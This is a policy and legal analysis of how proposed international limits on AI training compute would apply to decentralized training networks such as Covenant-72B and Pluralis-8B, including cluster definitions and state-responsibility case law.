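The lower estimate fits the history of the run much better. Covenant AI changed a setting around step 110,000, and at the usual pace the network would have needed at least about 54 days to get there. At 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, it would have done 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, almost nine times the total for the finished model.

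The chips' rated speed also supports the lower estimate. NVIDIA rates a B200 chip at roughly 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The 160 chips in 20 nodes could reach at most 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second in that format, well below the higher estimate. The lower estimate implies that the chips ran at about 22 percent of their rated speed, close to the 24 percent that Pluralis measured on its own run.

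The higher figure may describe the chips' theoretical speed. Their rated speed doubles in an 8-bit format, which would give the average of 24.4 active nodes a combined rating of about 8.8 × 10^17. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit the word "effective".

The projections in the same article also appear to start from a lower speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest networks could grow at least 30-fold, based on a volunteer project that reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing that by 30 gives a starting speed of about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

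The same ambiguity would arise under a treaty that limited computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a license above 10^17 FLOP per second. If an open network counts as one system, Templar's rated speed exceeded that threshold, but the speed it actually achieved did not.

### Whether open networks will reach the limits

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training projects had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. The largest centralized runs were still about 1,000 times larger, but they were growing only about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

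Slow internet connections will probably not stop this growth, according to the analysis. INTELLECT-1 used fairly simple methods to reduce the data that nodes exchange. Stronger compression could in theory support a model eight times as large, and a training run with about 64 times the compute, over the same connections.

Recruiting enough chips may be harder. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how many an open network could attract:

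- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
- Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

These comparisons imply that open networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but Epoch AI concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

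Most of the proposed limits are far below the frontier, which makes that conclusion less reassuring for a treaty. A network the size of Folding@home could break two of the four bans in 100 days, and one the size of Bitcoin could break all four. Covenant-72B would have needed about twice its compute to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 20-fold growth a year, open networks would reach that level in about three months, 10^25 in a year and 10^27 in about two and a half years.

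These dates are extrapolations, and growth has not been smooth. Pluralis-8B finished in June 2026, three months after the report on Covenant-72B appeared, and used about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. Pluralis had chosen small chips and a modest model to test its system, so the run is weak evidence of the most that a network could do.

The limits could also come down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and they propose restricting AI research partly to slow this decline. They would also let the head of the agreement's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. If the limit fell as fast as the estimate suggests, 10^24 would become about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, and a run the size of Covenant-72B would be illegal.

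The same compute may produce a weaker model in an open network than in a data center. In the tests that Epoch AI cites, splitting a run among eight nodes with a common low-communication method had the same effect as losing a third of its compute. Extending the pattern to 10,000 nodes suggests that a network would need about six times the compute of a single data center for the same result. A limit in FLOP does not adjust for this difference, so open networks would reach it with weaker models than data centers would.

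### Which chips the draft would cover

The draft by Scher and colleagues also regulates hardware, whether or not anyone is using it for training. It applies to a "covered chip cluster", meaning "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, or 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in 16-bit format. The threshold is 15,824 TFLOP/s or 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

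A standard Covenant-72B node exceeds the limit on its own. Its eight B200 chips together provide about 18,000 TFLOP/s, or 18 H100-equivalents, and about 1,440 gigabytes of memory. A single consumer graphics card is far below the limit. Even the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that was among the fastest in Pluralis-8B, provides only 504 TFLOP/s, or about half an H100-equivalent. Exceeding the limit on capacity would take 32 of these cards.

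Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match their limits on training. At half their rated speed in 8-bit format, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. So an owner could do a small run without supervision, but an illegal one would take too long to be practical.

A state might struggle to find clusters this small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually detect a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents because of its large cooling equipment. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and looks ordinary from outside, and a Covenant-72B node is smaller still. Sales records, cloud contracts and informants would probably be more useful than satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover consumer graphics cards.

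### Whether the whole network is one cluster

For Covenant-72B, the answer would make little difference to whether the hardware rules apply, because each standard node is a covered cluster anyway. For Pluralis-8B, it could determine whether they apply, because the chips together are well over the limit but no contributor's single card is. The chips in that run had a combined capacity of 39,749 TFLOP/s, or about 40 H100-equivalents, and the contributors' cards alone had up to 3.1 terabytes of memory.

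Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- **They are in the same place.** Contributors' machines mostly weren't. Pluralis's own 44 machines might have been, since *Agora* describes them as hosted in a datacenter. The 24 that ran the first and last stages had a capacity of about 12 H100-equivalents. If the other 20 used similar cards, the total was about 22, and the company's machines could have been a covered cluster without any volunteers.
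- **The bandwidth between them adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second.** Covenant-72B fails this test. At the speeds that Lidin and colleagues assumed, the uploads and downloads of 20 nodes add up to about 12 gigabits per second. Pluralis's machines had connections of about 1.2 gigabits each, or 53 in total, so they pass if the test counts what the connections could carry.
- **They are "networked to perform workloads together".** Joining computers together for one workload is the whole point of an open training network.

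The third test is the best argument for treating the network as one cluster. The drafters' notes support this reading because they say the threshold should make it difficult to spread training over many small groups of chips. The draft also forbids owners from networking small groups of chips into a cluster that meets the definition, which would be pointless if only chips in one building could form a cluster.

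Without this reading, there is a large loophole. Twenty sites with exactly 16 H100s each would all go unmonitored. If they could train together without losing any speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 37 days, instead of the two years one site would need.

The draft's requirements for states support counting each site separately. States must place every covered cluster within their jurisdiction in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and must register its location. A network that spans five countries can't be placed in one facility. The drafters' examples, such as three eight-chip servers in one building, are all machines in a single place. The drafters also wanted to spare hobbyists, but on the broad reading anyone who joined Pluralis-8B with one gaming card would own part of a covered cluster.

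A government could also argue for a middle position and count only the chips on its own territory. A country with 30 percent of Pluralis-8B's capacity would have about 12 H100-equivalents. That is below the capacity limit, though the cards' memory might still exceed the other limit.

The broad reading seems better, because if the third test applied only to chips in one place, the first test would make it redundant. But the duties that follow fit open networks badly. In practice, a state could comply by making the owners disconnect, since no one is likely to move a gaming card into an inspected data center. A separate rule for networks would be clearer than extending one written for buildings.

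### What the draft would require of each state

The main duty on training is in Article IV. Each state promises to stay below the limits itself and to "not permit" any person or company under its jurisdiction to exceed them. The other duties most relevant to open networks are:

- Before a run above 10^22 FLOP begins, the state must report it to the agreement's technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute.
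- American and Chinese inspectors must approve such a run in writing while "physically present at the training facility".
- A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it and halt it.
- Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the state must find all covered clusters on its territory and move them into declared facilities. It must then update its register of them at least every 90 days.
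- It must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips and notice when someone assembles a new cluster.

Both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would have needed approval under these rules. Neither was trained at a single facility that inspectors could visit, and nobody knew before training began who all the participants would be. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could hardly be both legal and open to anyone unless the technical body granted an exception.

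In the six-state example, the run used twice this draft's limit. State F, where the run operator is incorporated, would have trouble denying that an entity within its jurisdiction conducted the run. But the host states, A to E, could argue that their residents only contributed to it and that no state's share exceeded 0.6 × 10^24.

That defense may fail because the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, without requiring a single operator or location. Under that definition, all contributors could be conducting the same run. But each node's work also fits the definition on its own, and a host state would prefer to count it as a separate run.

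Host states have less room to argue under Article I, which obliges each state to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Under Article II, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption would cover even a hobbyist who joined to earn tokens, so part of a prohibited project would be taking place in each host state, including E, which hosts a tenth of the compute.

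The same states would struggle to meet the draft's duty to halt a discovered run, if that duty is read literally. E could disconnect its own nodes, but it has no power to stop a run built like Covenant-72B from continuing in the other four countries.

These duties also vary in strictness. A duty to "prevent" or "ensure" seems to require a result, while a duty to make "reasonable efforts" requires only trying. "Not permit" is harder to classify, because a government can hardly permit a run it doesn't know about, unless it also had a duty to find out.

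## What court rulings imply about attributing a run to a state

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state also promises to stay below the limits itself. A government breaks that promise if one of its agencies trains an oversized model, or if private people train one and international law treats their work as the government's own. A government that wanted to evade a limit could therefore try to fund or steer an open network and deny responsibility for the run.

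No international court appears to have ruled on AI training. The closest cases are about wars in which governments backed armed groups and then denied responsibility for what those groups did.

### Four routes to attribution

| Article | Whose conduct counts | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, from ministries and courts to local councils | They act in an official capacity, even on commercial business |
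| 5 | Other bodies with governmental powers under national law | They are using those powers at the time |
| 8 | Private people, companies and groups | They follow the state's instructions or act under its direction or control |
| 11 | Anyone | The state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own |

A few further articles cover special situations, such as revolutions. Beyond these, a state isn't responsible for other people's conduct unless it has specifically undertaken to be, according to the commentary in the United Nations edition of the Articles. A causal link is not enough, so a run would not become an act of the state just because cheap public electricity made it possible.

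A claimant must also show who acted. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard disputes arising from the 1979 revolution, required "reasonable certainty" about the actors and their association with the state. This standard would be hard to meet for nodes recorded only as wallet addresses or screen names.

Article 8 matters most for open networks. It attributes conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it, and proof of any one of these is enough. The article also covers groups without legal personality, which could include a loose collection of node owners. But the state must have instructed, directed or controlled the particular conduct that broke international law, and courts have disagreed about how much control that takes.

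### Paid agents and the contras

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, armed groups fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, and the International Court of Justice reached different conclusions about two sets of people in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

One set consisted of Latin Americans whom the CIA paid and instructed directly. American agents supervised and supplied the group when it mined Nicaraguan ports in early 1984. The Court attributed the mining to the United States. It did the same for a series of attacks on ports, oil facilities and a naval base, because American agents had helped plan, direct and support them.

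The Court did not attribute an air raid on Managua's airport to the United States. A press report suggested the attackers had bought their aircraft from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the agency had planned the raid or that its people had taken part.

The contras were a harder case. The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized their main force, and a former leader of that force testified that the CIA had chosen or approved its political leadership. Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so their killings and kidnappings of civilians were acts of the United States.

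The International Court of Justice considered two ways of reaching that result:

- **Complete dependence.** A group that is merely a state's instrument counts as one of its organs. The contras had depended heavily on American aid in the early years, but they continued fighting after the authority for military aid ended in October 1984. The Court also lacked evidence of how far Washington had used the leverage that its aid provided.
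- **Effective control.** The state must have controlled the operations in which the violations took place. The Court found that even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in financing, training, target selection and planning did not prove this.

The United States was still responsible for its own support of the contras. This distinction would matter under a compute agreement, because a ministry's decision to fund a run is always the state's own act, but it is wrongful only if the agreement forbids funding.

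### Overall control and effective control

In 1999 a different court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), adopted a looser test. The case concerned Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes around Prijedor, where captors held non-Serb civilians in several prison facilities after the takeover of the town in 1992, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. The ICTY tried individuals and could not rule on the responsibility of states. But some of the charges applied only in an international conflict, so its Appeals Chamber had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia.

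The ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* uses "overall control" over the armed group as the test. A state has overall control if it finances and equips the group and also helps plan and supervise its military operations. The state does not need to have ordered the particular crime.

The Chamber reasoned that members of an organized group do not act on their own. Such a group has a structure, a chain of command and a set of rules, according to an excerpt in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, from the database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor. A state that controls the leadership therefore also controls the members. For individuals and groups without military organization, the Chamber still required specific instructions from the state or its later public approval.

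The International Court of Justice returned to the question in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the July 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial support, including salaries for some officers. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), this support did not make the Bosnian Serb army an organ of Yugoslavia or its mere instrument.

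The Court then required instructions or effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred". It found neither. All the evidence indicated that members of the army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. The judges held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not itself committed genocide, but they found that it had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide.

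Suppose a government funds a company, helps it plan a training run of 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP and reviews its progress every month. The company then secretly extends the run past a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under the looser test, the government could be responsible for the breach because it took part in planning and supervision. Under the International Court of Justice's test, it probably would not be, because it neither directed nor controlled the part of the run that broke the limit.

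The Court objected that the ICTY had needed its overall control test only to classify a conflict, and that the test would make states responsible for too much. Supporters of the test reply that the ICTY deliberately applied the rules of state responsibility because the law of war had no rule of its own. This reply is somewhat persuasive as an account of what the ICTY did. But effective control is the safer assumption for a dispute between governments over a compute agreement, because such a dispute is much closer to the Bosnian case than to a criminal trial.

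### A university, a subsidy and a state fund

In the six-state example so far, everyone involved has been private, both the node owners in states A to E and the run operator in state F. Now suppose some of the governments were involved in the run.

In state A, a public university lends its GPUs. If A's law makes the university part of the state, the loan is A's act under Article 4, even if the deal was commercial. A also can't avoid responsibility by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as a state organ. If the university is a separate institution, however, A would normally be responsible only under Article 5, which covers the exercise of governmental authority. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as state conduct but whose ticket sales don't. Lending GPUs seems much closer to selling tickets, so Article 5 probably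 wouldn't make the loan A's act.

Tribunals have sometimes been more flexible. In *Helnan v. Egypt*, the arbitrators attributed to Egypt a state-owned company's part in privatizing the tourism industry, even though no law had officially given the company governmental authority. By that reasoning, A might be responsible if the university had joined the run to carry out a national AI program.

Attribution also depends on the capacity in which a person acts. A technician who uses the university's GPUs at night to earn tokens is acting privately. A department head who commits the GPUs in an official capacity acts for the state if the university is a state organ, even if the university's rules forbid it, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority.

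In state B, a ministry pays citizens to run nodes. If it subsidizes anyone who joins any training network, it is giving financial support, like the money for the contras, and the citizens' work would not be an act of B. If it contracts with citizens to join this particular run, on a set date and with specified software, it is instructing them. They would resemble the people whom the CIA paid to lay mines, and B would be responsible for what their nodes did.

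If B had given its instruction while the announced run was still legal, and the operator had doubled the run's length later, B could argue that the instruction was lawful. In general, a state does not assume the risk that people will carry out its lawful instructions in an unlawful way. B would lose this defense if it had effective control of the nodes, for example because its officials managed them remotely. It would then be responsible even if the owners had ignored a particular order.

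In state C, a sovereign wealth fund holds the network's tokens. Investing money is not an exercise of governmental authority, and public ownership of the fund does not by itself make the fund's conduct attributable to C. The commentary cites Iranian cases in which a state-owned oil company's seizure of property was not attributable to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other Iranian cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its control of the company to achieve a specific result.

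The fund's tokens could still give C considerable power, because on a network like Bittensor they could make the fund the leading validator. If C's finance ministry told the fund to take that role in the oversized run, the fund's selection of updates would be C's conduct. If the fund merely held the tokens, C would have only potential control. C could lower participants' pay by having the fund sell tokens, but that power resembles the United States' ability to cut off aid, which proved little without evidence of how the United States had used it.

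### A state instructs the operator or adopts the model

State F can exercise control most directly. If F tells the operator to train the oversized model, Article 8 attributes the operator's conduct to F, even though the operator is an ordinary company and training a model is not a governmental activity. F could not avoid attribution by using a shell company, because international law disregards separate incorporation when it is merely a device for evasion.

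If the operator had no autonomy at all, a claimant could argue that it was completely dependent on F. The claimant would then not have to prove that F gave an instruction for the particular run, but few companies would meet this test. An operator that could replace F's money with private investment would be less dependent than the contras were, and even they did not meet it.

The government of state D does nothing during training but starts using the finished model. Article 11 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) makes a state responsible "if and to the extent that" it acknowledges and adopts conduct as its own. The conduct here is the training. By using a published model that anyone could download, the government adopts the product but does not accept responsibility for how it was made.

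The classic example of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by private militants in 1979. Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the state. D would come close to this if it announced during training that the run was a national project and would continue under its authority.

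A state's vague expression of pride in a run would not be enough to attribute the run to that state. In the Bosnian case, Serbia's Council of Ministers issued a declaration after television showed a paramilitary unit murdering six prisoners. The International Court of Justice treated the declaration as a political statement, not as an admission of responsibility. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, who dissented, considered it a clear admission.

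If D trained the model further on its own computers, that training would be the government's own conduct, so attribution would not require Article 11. The lower limit for further training in the draft by Scher and colleagues would then apply.

### One node's share or the whole run

Attribution does not always put a state over the limit. The table assumes that A's university is a state organ that runs the nodes itself and supplies a tenth of A's compute, and that B's ministry instructs every node owner in B.

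| State | Attributable conduct | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | The university's nodes | 0.06 × 10^24 |
| B | All the nodes in B | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| C | Choosing updates, if the ministry directs the fund to do so | Very little |
| D | As much of the training as it adopts | Up to 2 × 10^24 |
| F | The operator's direction of the run, and perhaps the nodes' work | Up to 2 × 10^24 |

A and B are responsible for conduct that might not breach the agreement. If the limit applies to the compute each state itself uses, both are well below it and would be in breach only if the agreement also prohibited any contribution to an oversized run.

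The Court's finding on the mining of Nicaragua's harbors supports this participant-by-participant approach. The Court held the United States responsible for mines that the CIA's paid agents had laid. Its finding did not include the cruder mines that contras operating separately had apparently laid. By the same reasoning, B would be responsible for its paid node owners but not for the owners in C whose updates were averaged with theirs.

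The Court attributed entire attacks to the United States because American agents had taken part in planning and directing them. It did not divide the attacks into each person's share, although several people had different jobs in them and Nicaraguans and Americans sometimes flew helicopters. F would be in a similar position if it instructed an operator that controlled the whole run.

How much control the operator had would therefore matter. F's responsibility for the whole run would be easier to establish for a network like Pluralis-8B, which the company could stop at any time. With a network like Covenant-72B, which might have continued without its operator, F could argue that the node owners were independent volunteers whom it did not control.

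That argument would help F less if the agreement prohibited states from "conducting" or "directing" an oversized run. The operator's own decisions about the code, the data and the length of training would then put F in breach, whoever owned the chips. F would have a much better defense if the agreement limited only the FLOP performed by a state.

### Helping another state break the limit

A state that supports a run without controlling it may still be responsible for aid or assistance under Article 16, but only if it helps another state commit a wrongful act. If private people trained the model and no government broke the agreement, a state that lent them chips would not have assisted another state's wrongful act.

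Things change if F instructed the operator and thereby broke the agreement. Suppose that A's energy ministry then supplied a government data center for the run. A would be responsible under Article 16 on two conditions:

1. A knew the circumstances that made F's conduct wrongful.
2. The conduct would also have been wrongful if A had done it.

A meets the second condition because it is a party to the agreement. A state that had never joined would not meet it, so that state could help F without incurring responsibility under this article. If the agreement had few parties, many potential helpers would be in that position.

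Knowledge is often the harder condition to prove. In the Bosnian case, the Court considered whether Yugoslavia had been complicit in genocide, using a notion of aid close to that in Article 16. It found no complicity, by eleven votes to four, because the evidence did not conclusively show that the Belgrade authorities knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica when it was made.

Proving knowledge could be easier for an open training run, since operators often publish their plans. Nous Research's announced plan for Consilience, for instance, came to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than four times the limit in the example. A ministry that helped after such an announcement could hardly claim not to know the run's planned size, though it might still say it did not know another government was behind it.

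It is less clear whether the helper must also want the breach. The text of Article 16 requires knowledge. The United Nations edition of the commentary on the next article describes the aid as given "with a view to" the wrongful act, which suggests some purpose. A could use this difference to argue that it was only trying to sell electricity.

Under the same commentary, A is responsible only to the extent of its help. Under Article 17, a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act is responsible for the whole act, but supplying a data center falls far short of directing F.

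The Bosnian ruling also shows how a treaty can fill the gap left by Article 16. The Bosnian Serb army was not a state, but the Court could still examine Yugoslavia's help to it because the Genocide Convention has its own rule on complicity. A compute agreement could likewise prohibit governments from knowingly assisting private runs above the limit.

### When several states are responsible

If F and A jointly instructed the operator of a run, both could be responsible for the same act. Under Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an injured state could then bring a claim against either. That state could not recover more than its total loss, and whichever of F and A paid could seek a contribution from the other.

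Article 47 is less useful against the five host states. It applies when several states are responsible for "the same" wrongful act, but each host's failure to control the nodes on its territory would be a separate act. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, written by a group of international lawyers (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020), addresses this type of case. It proposes that states share responsibility when their wrongful acts contribute to an "indivisible injury", whether they committed one wrongful act together or several separate ones.

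Harm caused by a jointly trained model fits the idea of an indivisible injury unusually well. Suppose criminals use the model in an attack that causes $100 million of damage in another country. Because training averages the contributions together, nobody could assign a particular part of the damage to state E's tenth of the compute.

Under the Guiding Principles, each responsible state would owe full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. E might have to pay the whole $100 million and then try to recover part of it from the others. The Principles contain no formula for dividing the amount among the states. E could argue that its nodes made no difference, since the run would still have reached 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP without them. But the Principles allow for cumulative contributions, so this argument would not necessarily relieve E of the obligation to pay.

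The Principles are limited in two ways that matter for a compute agreement. They require each state to have committed a wrongful act of its own, so they cannot turn five lawful contributions into a breach. They also define injury as material or non-material damage and exclude the purely legal injury of a broken promise. An oversized model that had not yet harmed anyone would therefore fall outside their main rules on shared responsibility, even though a compute limit is meant to prevent such harm.

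Nollkaemper and colleagues also propose a lower standard for a state that assists another. It would share responsibility if it knew *or should have known* the circumstances and both states contributed to the damage. A similar rule would apply to states that act together toward agreed goals. The lower standard would make it harder for A's energy ministry to avoid asking who was behind the run.

The Principles are not binding law, and their drafters acknowledge that some of their interpretations are new. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) criticizes their treatment of a single wrongful act for further complicating an already complicated subject. For now, a claimant would be unwise to rely on them without support from the text of the agreement.

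### Whether networks need a looser test

The effective-control test gives governments a reason to provide support but leave the details to others. Writers on cyber operations have raised this concern about states that outsource hacking to private groups. An open training network could provide even better cover, because a government's contribution would be hard to distinguish from those of the many independent participants.

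The ICTY's Appeals Chamber favored a looser test because it thought states should answer for groups they entrust with tasks, even when the groups disobey. Al-Khasawneh also argued for a looser test in his dissent, saying that overall control should be enough where a state and a group share a criminal purpose. He added that a strict test is harder to meet because states often conceal evidence of their involvement.

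It is also unclear what would count as an "operation" in a training run. Training Covenant-72B took about 10^20 FLOP per round, so a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP at that rate would take nearly 20,000 rounds. If each round were a separate operation, a claimant could not realistically prove that a government controlled every one. This is a reason to treat the whole run as the operation rather than abandon the test, because only the accumulated work of many rounds can break a limit on total compute.

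The looser "overall control" test would do little to help attribute a leaderless network's run to a state. The ICTY justified the test by the hierarchy of armed groups, whose members obey a commander, but node owners can leave whenever they like and may not know who else is taking part. The test might make a government responsible for a well-organized run operator that it supported, but attributing the conduct of unorganized node owners would still require the government's specific instructions or later approval.

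It could also make too many governments responsible. Several states might fund the same network and help plan its work, as they do with other research projects. If that were enough, each could become responsible for an oversized run it had opposed. Governments might then withdraw from open research altogether, including from runs far below the limit.

The stricter test may be easier to meet in training than in war. Someone has to make the main decisions about a run, as Covenant AI did. If a government had ordered those decisions, messages, contracts and payment records might prove it. For an organized run, access to such evidence would probably help a claimant more than a lower standard of control.

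A government could also use AI agents to operate nodes or manage a subnet. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about designing agents that refuse to break treaties, argues that the Articles should evolve to make the acts of such agents attributable to the states that deploy them, without requiring states to recognize the agents as legal persons. This seems sensible for a government's own agents, since the government could otherwise easily use them to avoid responsibility. The article does not cover agents that private actors deploy, so if token holders handed a subnet to an agent, attribution would still require some other link to a state.

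## What court rulings imply about a state's failure to stop its part of a run

A government may have broken the agreement by letting an oversized run happen, even if it neither joined nor directed the run, just as Serbia broke its duty to prevent a genocide that it had not committed. The International Court of Justice explained in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state that neglects its duty to regulate private companies is responsible for its own omission, whether or not the companies' emissions can be attributed to it.

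The rulings suggest that a claimant would have to show four things:

1. The state had a duty to prevent or stop the conduct.
2. It knew of the danger or should have known.
3. It had some means of acting.
4. It did not take reasonable measures.

### How courts have applied these conditions

The oldest of the main cases began on October 22, 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that a state must not "allow knowingly" its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Control of the territory by itself neither proves that the state knew nor shifts the burden of proof. But outsiders can rarely collect evidence inside another country, so the Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt.

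The indirect evidence against Albania was strong. Its forces had watched the channel closely since May and had fired toward British cruisers. The nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. When experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout point on a moonless night, observers saw and heard it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. On the day of the explosions, Albania had almost two hours to warn the approaching ships and did nothing.

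A later dispute, over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, clarified what counts as reasonable measures. The International Court of Justice (2010) read the treaty as requiring due diligence, rejecting Argentina's argument that Uruguay had to guarantee there would be no pollution. A state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. If a project could do significant harm across a border, the state must make sure that someone assesses the likely effects before it goes ahead and that monitoring continues once it is running.

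In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to cooperate while the mills were being planned, but not its duties to protect the environment. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a lack of due diligence. A government that accused another of failing to stop its GPU owners from joining a run would have similar trouble proving it. It might do better to accuse the other government of failing to report or consult, which is easier to document.

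A government can't always wait for proof of a risk before acting. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep seabed activities, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The International Court of Justice endorsed that passage in 2025.

The International Court of Justice (2007) took a similar view in the Bosnian case, holding that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Yugoslavia had this duty even if its leaders did not know of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, because they knew how dangerous the situation was. A European Union negotiator had raised his concerns with President Slobodan Milošević on July 14, 1995, while the killings were under way. Yugoslavia's leaders also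 had more influence over the killers than any other government, and they had not shown that they used it.

States have accepted a related idea for cyber operations, though only as a voluntary norm. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A later group added in 2021 that states should take reasonable steps to deal with such an act once they learn of it, but are not expected to monitor all online activity on their territory. Governments still disagree about whether international law already makes this a binding duty.

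### Whether a state can know what a few GPUs are doing

To show that state A should have known, a claimant would need to establish that A could have discovered both that the run was going to exceed the limit and that some of its nodes were in A.

The first is often easy to discover from the operator's published plans. An operator could conceal those plans, but open networks need publicity to attract participants.

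The nodes' locations are much harder to discover. A node in a run like Covenant-72B is one server, perhaps in a building with thousands of others. It contacts a commercial storage service about every 21 minutes, which could look like an ordinary backup. A gaming card in someone's home is even less conspicuous.

A court could test a government's claim of ignorance with an experiment like the one with the boat in the Corfu Channel case. It could ask experts to operate a node in A and see whether the authorities notice it with their usual tools. If they do not, the court could hardly infer that A must have known about the real nodes.

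Another government could remove this difficulty by telling A where the nodes are. Some operators have useful records, such as Pluralis's log of the internet addresses used to request access. If state F obtained similar records from the operator, it could send each host state a list of addresses. The addresses might belong to relays, so the list would not prove that the nodes were in A, but A could no longer ignore the possibility. Under the Corfu Channel ruling, a state can't answer a request for an explanation merely by pleading ignorance. It may also have to describe, up to a point, what it did to find out.

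The International Court of Justice's climate opinion bears on how hard A must look before anyone warns it. The court expected states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk and to use readily available technology to address it. It expected more of states with greater resources, and it accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the capacity to obtain or use the information.

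By analogy, a rich country should probably ask its data center operators who is renting powerful servers for months at a time. Expecting any country to check how every gaming card is used would be much less reasonable. A registration duty could give governments some of this information without a special investigation.

A state would usually have time to act on it, since a network as fast as Covenant AI's would need almost five months to reach the limit.

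### Whether one state's action would make a difference

If state E found and disconnected its nodes, the run might continue as before. Covenant-72B had spare nodes, and Lidin and colleagues report that the rewards encouraged newcomers to join quickly when others left. On average, about 7.5 of the active nodes did not contribute to a given step, which is about as many as A would have hosted if it had 30 percent of the active nodes.

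The unused nodes were not a fully dependable reserve. Some had submitted poor or suspicious work, and on average about three of the 20 places for contributors went unfilled. When participation fell, the team lengthened the schedule, so losing nodes could delay a run without reducing its final size.

The table applies this to the six-state example. It assumes that the full network runs at the speed estimated for Covenant AI's network, that host states disconnect their nodes at the start, and that nobody replaces those nodes. At that speed, the run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would take the full network about 289 days.

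| Who disconnects their nodes | Compute after 289 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 × 10^24 | 145 |
| E | 1.8 × 10^24 | 161 |
| A | 1.4 × 10^24 | 207 |
| A and B | 0.9 × 10^24 | 322 |
| All five hosts | 0 | Never |

No host state could have kept the run below the limit by acting alone. State A could have delayed the run by about two months and State E by about two weeks. With enough spare nodes elsewhere, there would be no delay at all. Each host could then argue, perhaps correctly, that its inaction made no difference.

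In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that a state accused of failing to prevent genocide can't excuse its inaction by claiming, or even proving, that its best efforts would have failed. Such a claim is usually hard to prove, and several states acting together might succeed where one would not. A state breaches its duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide.

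E could try to use that last phrase by arguing that disconnecting its nodes would contribute nothing, not even a delay, if a spare node would replace each one immediately. But the other hosts had the same duty, and if all five had fulfilled it, no nodes would have been left. If E's argument were accepted, a network could free every host state from its duty by spreading its nodes thinly and keeping a few in reserve.

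### From genocide and emissions to a compute limit

The Court warned in 2007 that it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. What a state must do depends on the treaty's wording and on what the treaty aims to prevent. A court might expect governments to do less to prevent a breach of a technical limit than to prevent genocide, which is among the gravest crimes.

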